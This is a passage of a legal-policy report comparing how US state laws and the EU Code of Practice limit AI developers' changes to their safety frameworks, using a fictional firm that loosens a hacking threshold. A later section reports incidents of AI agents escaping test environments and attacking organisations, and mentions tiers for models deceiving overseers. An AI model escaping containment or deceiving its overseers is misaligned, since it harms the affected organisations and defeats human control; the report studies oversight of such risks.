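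The 30 days are therefore less useful than they seem to a company that loosens its framework to release a model. They are more useful when the change concerns a model the company uses only internally, because no public report is due in the meantime. This gap is important because thresholds for AI research would matter most for internal use.

#### Other doubtful points

The transparency report must cover assessments that the developer carried out "pursuant to" its framework. Larkfield ran its test before day 0, under the old version, and the model crossed the old threshold. Larkfield can probably reuse the result, since only the passing score has changed. If the new version had also replaced the test, Larkfield would have a weaker case for releasing the model without running the new test.

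Larkfield might also restore the old threshold on day 20, then claim on day 30 that it has nothing to publish because its framework is back where it started. The better reading is that it made two material modifications and must publish a justification for each. Otherwise, a company could grant itself secret exceptions as long as each lasted less than a month.

In its justification, Larkfield could write, perhaps correctly, that a score of three out of five was a crude measure of how well real hospitals defend themselves. Nothing expressly requires it to mention that a model had just scored four. Leaving this out might count as misleading, but the Attorney General would first have to learn about the score.

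### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill on 12 June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The bill also required the developer to use appropriate safeguards and write a protocol describing protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk if they worked.

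That legal minimum would have changed the Larkfield case. Larkfield could still have raised its threshold, but the threshold would not have decided whether it could release the model. The state's Attorney General could have argued that the model posed an unreasonable risk regardless of Larkfield's protocol, because it could break into four out of five hospital networks and nobody outside the company had tested its safeguards. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction.

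Larkfield would have had less time, too. A developer had to publish its protocol before deploying a model, so on the natural reading Larkfield would have had to post the revised version by day 7. It would also have had to send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division.

The minimum's obvious weakness was that the New York State Senate's text did not define "unreasonable". Developers would have had to guess which risks counted, and a court might well have looked to other developers' frameworks for the answer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses the ban under the heading of strict liability, meaning liability without fault. That label is only partly right, because the ban did not depend on what the developer knew or intended, but a court would still have had to decide which risks were reasonable.

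Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite it. The changes followed pressure from the technology industry, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a close copy of California's law. Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

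The ban on deployment disappeared, as did the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the standard that the protocol had to meet. So did several provisions that would have helped outsiders to catch a quiet change:

- Developers no longer have to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them.
- They no longer have to keep dated records of every revision for as long as the model is in use plus five years.
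- The Attorney General lost the right to see the protocol on request with almost nothing blacked out.
- The ban on misleading statements no longer mentions omissions, although it now also covers statements that the developer did not know were false.

The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties and removed the express power to seek an injunction.

The final version is, however, stricter in some ways about changes to a framework. The June 2025 text required developers to implement their protocols and publish material modifications, but not to give reasons. The New York State Senate's final text adds an explicit duty to comply with the framework and a duty to justify changes within 30 days. New York gave up its rule about how safe a model must be and gained a clearer rule about explaining changes, which is a very good trade for a company in Larkfield's position.

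When a framework changes, New York's law adds only the words "in detail" and the powers of a new office to what California's SB53 requires. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the state Assembly, said in the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* that it "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways". That is fair on incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

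### Does "in detail" demand more than California's wording?

California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Because the topics are nearly identical, the difference in wording looks deliberate, and courts usually try to give such differences some meaning. "Handles" also suggests describing what the developer does in practice, whereas "approaches" could mean little more than its attitude.

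If the wording does make a legal difference, it would matter most for tests. A company that writes that it relies on expert judgement to assess cyber ability has described an approach, but it has hardly described in detail how it handles a threshold. To do that, it would have to name its main tests and the results that would count as crossing the threshold. Larkfield could then no longer swap its hospital networks for harder ones without modifying its framework, and the 30-day rule would cover many changes that a developer can make in California without disclosing them.

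Lawyers who advise developers don't seem to expect much difference between the New York and California laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* recommends that companies check whether they can reuse their existing documents. Before the final signing, Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* described the two states as having "largely converged". Governor Hochul said the New York law created "a unified benchmark" with California. A judge who heard these views would hesitate to penalise a company whose framework satisfied the California text.

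The phrase probably entitles New York to ask for named tests and criteria. It can't require more than that, because a developer can describe a very weak threshold in great detail. Developers may also black out material to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, which are the most likely grounds for hiding the details of a hacking test. Still, a company that publishes one framework for both states would have to meet the more demanding standard, so Californians would also see any extra detail that New York obtains.

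### What New York's new office could add

New York's amended act created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the state's Department of Financial Services to carry it out. Under the New York State Senate's text, DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. Neither California nor Illinois gave an agency comparable power over frameworks.

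DIGIT could usefully define "material modification" and "in detail". It could also require a developer to publish the old text beside the new one, or to say whether any of its models had already reached the threshold it was changing. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul promised frameworks with "standardized criteria". The final text contains standard topics but no criteria, so any criteria will have to come from DIGIT.

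Advance notice would be harder for DIGIT to require. The statute gives developers 30 days to publish a change, so a rule requiring publication before the change took effect might contradict it. DIGIT could perhaps use the registration rules instead. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the developer must renew it whenever that information materially changes. If DIGIT required the statement to list capability thresholds, Larkfield would have to file its new threshold before releasing the model on day 7.

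This would stretch the text. The legislature listed names, addresses, owners and contact details for the statement, and a developer would surely object that thresholds don't belong with them. The penalty for having no current statement is also only $1,000 a day. But the registration rule is the nearest thing in these laws to a duty to notify the state before a release. Illinois has a very similar rule.

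DIGIT could not set a threshold or veto a change. Its extra powers concern information, and its power to implement the act would not let it recreate a deployment limit that the legislature had just repealed.

The office is only beginning its work. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of its first full-time employee in September 2026 and said that Hochul wanted to explore ways to build on the act. In November the state opened its registration portal and launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. A reviewer who reads successive versions would be well placed to spot a raised threshold, but would have no power under the act to reject it. So far the office does not appear to have altered the rule on framework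 changes. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November, describes new guidance on quarterly risk summaries but repeats the 30-day rule as the legislature wrote it.

### What Illinois's auditors will judge

Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, its main novelty is that developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. New York's strict June 2025 bill had no comparable requirement.

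The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's law. A developer must describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, but the Act omits New York's requirement to do so "in detail". The developer has the same 30 days to publish and justify a material modification. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, The Paypers reports, and from then on developers must register, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The duties to have a framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

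The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read material on its premises.

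Under the law, the audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks. In Larkfield's case, the auditor could check whether the framework addresses all ten topics, whether Larkfield followed it, whether the transparency report appeared on time, and whether the company published its change with a justification by day 30. The auditor has no mandate to call a threshold of five networks out of five reckless. Even the auditor's recommendations are supposed to concern how the developer can better ensure its own compliance.

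The audit report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. An auditor could use this assessment to criticise a company whose managers can rewrite a threshold in an afternoon with no internal review. Criticism of how Larkfield makes changes could embarrass the company, but the new threshold would remain in effect.

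Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to independent verification. That is right about broken promises, because an auditor with access to the test records can discover that a model scored four when the framework in force specified three, which a reader of a short public summary could easily miss. The audit changes little when a company makes weak promises, since there is less to verify.

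The audits may also help answer which version of the framework governs a release. To state whether Larkfield substantially complied, an auditor must decide whether the old or the new threshold applied on day 7. If auditors routinely treat unpublished changes as having no force, companies will learn to publish first, even without a court ruling. But audits are annual, so an auditor might not examine a release until many months after customers began using the model.

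Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Those officials can ask for access to the report itself, but the Illinois law lets developers redact that version too. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees all the evidence on whether a company followed its framework.

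### The three laws against the four duties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Publish | A framework on ten topics and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail"; DIGIT can ask for more | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
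| Follow own text | Yes, but unclear whether an unpublished change already counts | Yes, with the same doubt | Yes, with the same doubt; an outside auditor checks every year |
| Justify changes | Within 30 days of a material modification, with no standard for the reasons | The same; DIGIT could define the terms | The same; the auditor can check that a justification appeared on time |
| Legal minimum | None for thresholds or safeguards | None since the 2026 rewrite removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment | None; the auditor judges compliance only |

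## How does the EU Code of Practice limit changes to a framework?

A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice can raise its own thresholds without asking anyone. But it must send the complete new version of its framework to a regulator within five business days, keep its methods state of the art, and go ahead with a model only if it can justify the remaining risk as acceptable. California, New York and Illinois have nothing like the last two conditions, which concern how well a framework controls risk, not just whether the developer publishes and follows it.

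### The AI Act and the Code

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Roughly, this means a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, is reviewing the Act's threshold.

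Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Safety frameworks and capability thresholds come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 doesn't mention them. Only the Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to between five and fifteen companies.

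According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can show that it meets Article 55 by following the chapter. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, then concentrates its enforcement on whether the company does what the Code requires.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI, which signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, is also on the list, so it has now promised to write one for any model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign and complained that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

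Meta still has to obey the Act. A company that doesn't sign must tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore a standard for comparison even for companies that reject it, but those companies have no duty to keep a framework or to explain changes to one.

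A signatory can also withdraw at any time, which limits how firmly the Code can hold it to a threshold. A company that left because a threshold had become inconvenient would still have to meet its Article 55 duties and persuade officials who had read its old framework that a weaker one was enough. That should deter a sudden exit, though no major developer appears to have tried one.

### How far a developer chooses its own thresholds

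The *Safety & Security Chapter* (the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text) lists what a framework must contain. A signatory must describe its risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, the points in development at which it will run quick tests, who is responsible for what, and how it will update the document. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

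That estimate could make a late change hard to justify. Suppose the fictional Larkfield AI predicted in January that it would cross its next cyber tier in the autumn. If it raises the tier in October, it can't easily claim that it didn't expect the model to reach the tier, or that the tier was never meant for such models.

A systemic risk tier is the Code's version of a capability threshold. The signatory must define its tiers in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks:

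- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For other systemic risks, a company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The list prevents some of the removals described earlier. OpenAI could not leave persuasion out of the framework it gives the AI Office, and Anthropic could not leave radiological and nuclear risks out of its own.

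The Code doesn't set the level of any tier, whether as a number of deaths, an amount of damage or a test score. A company must justify how its tiers ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, but it also writes the criteria for acceptability. The rule that a company must have a tier its model hasn't reached is easy to satisfy, because the company can raise a tier above the level that a finished model has reached.

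The AI Office could challenge a tier that a plainly dangerous model fails to reach. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and such a tier would not fit that definition. But the AI Office would need to show that the model was dangerous, and it has no agreed measure of how much danger is too much.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they apply their tiers. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, abilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that users get around. A model that falls just short of a tier may therefore have to count as having reached it. Each signatory chooses the size of its margin but must give the AI Office the details.

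### When a developer must stop

A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. Where necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it.

On paper, this commits signatories to pause, with no condition about what rivals do. Anthropic gave up its own general commitment to pause in February 2026 but was still a signatory in September. These positions are compatible because Anthropic decides, at least at first, which risks are acceptable. The Code requires a company to act if it concludes that a model is too dangerous, and gives the AI Office grounds to dispute a company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

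### What "state of the art" adds

Whenever a company writes or updates its framework, the framework must be "at least state-of-the-art". The same standard applies to the company's tests, its models of how harm could happen and its estimates of risk. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, which is the set of methods developers accept among themselves as the best. A company may use less advanced methods only if they let it conclusively rule out the risk.

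This works as a legal minimum that rises as methods improve, and the minimum is clearest for tests. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the attackers the company is worried about would. If Larkfield switched to a cyber test that didn't give the model the hacking tools real criminals use, it would fall below the standard even if its new framework expressly allowed the test. The duty therefore limits loosening through classification, which the American state laws barely limit.

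It is less clear how the state of the art applies to the level of a threshold. Research can show whether Larkfield's test networks resemble real hospital networks, but not how many break-ins society should tolerate. The AI Office could compare a company's tiers with those of other developers, and a company whose tiers were much laxer than the rest would have trouble defending them. If several leading developers loosened their tiers around the same time, the comparison would prove much less.

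The Code is most specific about security. A signatory's safeguards must protect against outside criminals, described as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. They must also protect against insiders, including senior researchers and industrial spies who have got jobs at the company. Under the Code, a company would struggle to justify an exclusion like Anthropic's for sophisticated insiders, because the text names them. It doesn't name government hackers, so the safeguards must cover them only if the company identifies them among the "other expected threat actors".

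### Can a developer lower its safeguards because of rivals?

Under the Code, developers must keep risks acceptable even if a rival releases a dangerous model. The chapter has no equivalent of OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements after such a release, but a few provisions do take other companies' models into account.

The Code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, so a signatory doesn't have to protect it against theft. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little. The exemption covers more models as downloadable ones improve, but it never covers a model that is more capable than all of them.

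The Code also lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company can skip independent outside evaluations. But the company must know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have been on the market before the Code was published, or have gone through the full assessment with a report to the AI Office. A closed model from a careless competitor would fail several of these conditions, whereas OpenAI's clause applies when a competitor has been careless.

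The Code is less clear about a company that argues its model adds little danger because attackers could use a rival's instead. Companies must judge whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify whether they may subtract the danger that would exist anyway. It even suggests studying what other models on the market can do. The AI Office could reply that a risk still stems from a model when another model poses it too, since otherwise two developers could each use the other's model as an excuse. That seems the better reading because the Code is meant to reduce risk, but no public decision has confirmed it. A company that made this argument about a rival's model would at least have to explain it in its report to the AI Office.

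### Recording changes and reporting on models

A signatory must record every update to its framework, however small, in a changelog that gives a version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. This avoids the problem in California, where the term "material modification" is undefined. A company that reinterprets its framework without changing the text has no update to record, but it must keep a record of the key decisions in its risk assessments and show it to the AI Office on request.

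The company must also check whether its framework is still adequate. It must do this at least once a year, counting from its model's release, and sooner if it has reason to think that a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities has materially undermined the framework. The review must list and explain every case since the last review in which the company didn't follow its framework. California's yearly review doesn't have to include these cases.

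A company must give the AI Office its full, unredacted updated framework within five business days of confirming it. A version is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The company therefore notifies the AI Office after making its decision, and the Code gives the Office no power to approve or reject the new text. But a company that uses a new threshold can't keep calling the version a draft for long, because an unapproved draft gives it no good basis for releasing a model.

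The public may learn much less than the regulator. Signatories need to publish a summary of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Code sets no deadline for publication. California's 30-day rule is more useful to the public, but the EU rule gives a regulator more information, and sooner.

The company must also write a report for each model, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, describing the conditions under which that explanation would stop holding, and saying how it decided to go ahead. The report must include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers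 the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report every six months. It must also update the report if the case that a model's risk is acceptable has materially weakened, which would cover a decision to remove an important safeguard from a model already on sale.

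### Larkfield's higher threshold under the Code

In the earlier example, Larkfield had a model that broke into four of five test networks. A week before releasing it, Larkfield raised its threshold from three networks to all five. The model had undergone none of the promised thirty days of outside testing. Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code and its board approves the change on a Monday.

| Day | What Larkfield must do | What the AI Office could do |
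|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Treat the old tier as reached and apply its safeguards | Ask for test results, if it has a reason to |
| 0 | Record how and why it changed the tier | Nothing in particular, because it doesn't yet know |
| By day 7 | Send the complete new framework | Compare the two versions, ask questions and propose talks |
| 7 (release) | Send the model report, including the score of four, or an interim report | Challenge the justification and ask for more evidence |
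| By day 28 | Send the full report if it sent an interim one | Seek access to the model and evaluate it |
| Afterwards | Monitor the model and update the report | Ask for safeguards, restrictions, withdrawal or a recall |

Larkfield must send the new framework by the day of the release, so customers could be using the model before any official has read the change. The AI Office would still be much better informed than its counterpart in California, because it would receive a changelog in which Larkfield explains why it considers five networks the right number and, soon afterwards, a report showing that the model had just broken into four networks.

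Larkfield may also have left too little time between revising its framework and releasing the model. A signatory must have confirmed "the Framework" at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. If this rule covers revised versions, Larkfield can't rely on one that is only seven days old. The rule appears among the provisions on creating a framework, and those on updating one contain no waiting period, so the structure of the text favors Larkfield. The AI Office could answer that signatories agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and that a two-week rule achieves little if a company can replace the framework the next day.

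Larkfield still needs outside testing, whatever its threshold. The Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to a reference model or the developer searched early for evaluators and found none. Neither exception applies here. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Those four weeks are almost as long as the thirty days Larkfield wanted to avoid.

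Larkfield would also have to explain why its safety margin is adequate. The model got into four networks out of five, one short of the new tier, and slightly better tools might have got it into the fifth. If Larkfield said that the fifth network was far harder than the others, the AI Office could ask for the evidence.

Larkfield can therefore change the threshold lawfully, but it probably can't release the model on day 7 and still follow the Code. This is mainly because the rules on testing and justification apply wherever it sets the threshold.

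### What the AI Office can order

If Larkfield released the model anyway, the AI Office would have powers under the Act itself. The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the first, which is to request the company's documents and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the company before it sends the request.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. In Larkfield's case, the experts could rerun the hospital test with better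 tools.

The strongest powers are in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a company to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. It can fine companies that break the rules.

One clause of this article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. So the Commission can't use that clause to tell Larkfield to restore its old threshold. It would have to evaluate the model and find serious cause for concern, or go straight to restricting the product, and both are bigger steps than correcting a document.

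Article 93 also lets the Commission make a company's commitments binding, including a commitment to keep a threshold, but only if the company offers them. If Larkfield offered, during a structured dialogue, to keep the limit at three networks and complete its outside testing, the Commission could make that offer binding by formal decision. Larkfield could then no longer undo it by publishing a new version and a changelog. A company facing a possible recall has good reason to make such an offer. None of the state laws in the previous section gives officials a comparable power over frameworks.

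### What has happened since 2 August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The later deadline matters less for the framework of a company that has also released a newer model with systemic risk, because the company already has duties for that model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a proposed delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

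Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged it to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

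The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A Commission spokesman said they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another about copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions.

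The next requests followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

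In October the AI Office asked both companies for information about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. With the last question, the Office came close to asking whether they had updated their frameworks, since a serious incident can oblige a signatory to review its framework. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* reports that the Commission had the replies by 24 November.

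As of early December 2026, no formal proceeding, fine, restriction or recall under these powers is public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission also has not publicly challenged any company's choice of tier or any change to a framework, so the meaning of "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" remains largely untested.

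The incidents have also raised doubt about how early the rules apply. Signatories to the Code promise to stop developing or using a model whose risks are unacceptable, but some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. On that view, the AI Office would struggle to enforce a tier meant to halt development before a model leaves the laboratory, such as one for AI that automates AI research.

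## Can a developer loosen its voluntary policy without changing the legally binding document?

A developer can do this if it keeps the two documents separate. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one framework to comply with the law and another for their voluntary commitments, which are more demanding in some respects. SB 53's duties to follow a framework and to justify changes apply to the legal document. Anthropic's commitment to pause was in its voluntary policy, so the company could probably drop it in February 2026 without changing the legal document.

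### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a second document alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to do so. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it had said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other companies already did, and gave the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. The law firm ZwillGen expected large developers to compile their existing policies into a single framework.

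Anthropic said it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and describe best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, such as a threat to human existence, rather than as SB 53 defines it. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition in "separate compliance frameworks".

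The table compares the July 2026 version of the policy with the compliance framework as Anthropic describes it.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation |
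| Thresholds | A described ability or use for each risk | A system of tiers |
| Safeguards | At least the current ASL-3 protections for weapons; mainly reports and public goals for the rest | Mitigations for the listed risks, protection of model weights, a process for safety incidents |
| Duty to halt | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on rivals | None that Anthropic mentions |

The biggest gap concerns automated AI research. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models past its AI research threshold, but automated research is not among the risks it lists for its compliance framework or in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic therefore probably had no legal duty to justify rewording the threshold in April and again in July 2026.

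The voluntary policy and the compliance framework overlap in practice. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that it tested the model's risks under both. If Anthropic weakened a test that both documents rely on, it might have to change the compliance framework too.

### Did dropping the pause commitment require a change to the legal text?

The revision would have affected the compliance framework only if the framework contained the commitment or incorporated the voluntary policy. Anthropic's descriptions suggest that it did neither. Williams and Freund noted that the revision left existing safeguards in place, so a legal document describing current practice would have remained accurate.

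If the rule had applied, Anthropic would have had until 26 March 2026 to publish the modified framework and its reasons. It published long explanations, but presented them as reasons for revising a voluntary policy. Its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes SB 53 as a requirement the company meets through other public documents, including the compliance framework. Anthropic does not appear to have treated the change as a material modification under the statute, though its public statements don't make clear whether it edited the compliance framework at the same time.

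Anthropic does seem to have edited that framework at some point. Its December description of the framework didn't mention harmful manipulation, but the description it updated on 23 July 2026 does. The most likely reason for the addition is that the EU Code of Practice requires tiers for that risk. A new risk category is probably a material modification. If so, California required Anthropic to publish a justification for adding the risk to the framework, but not for removing the pause from its voluntary policy. Outsiders would have had trouble tracking such an edit, because Anthropic first posted the framework in a form that was hard to download or copy.

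Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally binding document made little difference to the public in February, because Anthropic explained the main change anyway. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which is stricter than SB 53's 30-day allowance. But the Attorney General could have enforced that promise if the policy had been the legally binding document.

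The difference in definitions gave Anthropic a genuine reason to have a second document, even if it had planned no changes to its policy. Karnofsky had long been pushing for the revision, so the company probably knew in December that large changes were coming. That at most suggests that Anthropic kept the policy out of the legal text because it planned to weaken it.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's framework duty began. It didn't say in the announcement which document had served as its California framework until then. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois House passed SB 315 on the same day, and calls OpenAI's document a voluntary governance structure. That is wrong for California, because OpenAI identifies the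 document as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must have under the EU Code.

OpenAI calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the legal document applies the framework's "relevant parts". Most of the parts OpenAI left out are firmer than the ones it included.

The thresholds carried over fairly well. The legal document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. But AI self-improvement, which has its own thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, appears in the legal document only as one source of loss of control. The loss-of-control tiers are based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive its overseers, not on how much it speeds up AI research.

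The legal document is much vaguer about safeguards. The Preparedness Framework specifies which kinds of protection a model needs at each tier. In the legal document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that bring risk down to an acceptable level, and doesn't tie any particular measure to a tier. It could therefore drop a safeguard without editing the legal text, as long as it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

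OpenAI also promises in the legal document not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it makes no equally clear promise to stop developing one. OpenAI says that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". A regulator could infer that development must otherwise stop, but that inference is a weak basis for requiring a halt. The document's risk process covers models that OpenAI has released, and only some risks from models it uses internally.

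OpenAI could probably delete the Critical halt from the Preparedness Framework without changing its legal document. The Attorney General's best objection would be that OpenAI promises, near the end of the legal document, to keep it up to date with the company's "policies and procedures with respect to" SB 53 and the EU Code. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, so a change in how it manages a catastrophic risk would arguably have to appear in the legal document, with published reasons. OpenAI could reply that the promise covers only procedures for complying with SB 53 and the Code. OpenAI would probably win on the halt, but it would have a weaker case if it had changed a test that it uses for both documents.

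The legal document is stricter in one respect, because it has no competitor clause. If OpenAI used the clause in its Preparedness Framework to match a careless rival, the legal document would still require it to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI makes that judgement itself and might well take rivals into account, but it has promised to record its reasons.

### What do other developers use?

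Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all had voluntary policies before SB 53 took effect. METR listed them in December 2025, but that list can't show which document each company now uses to comply.

| Developer | Voluntary policy | Statutory framework in California | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework | Separate texts |
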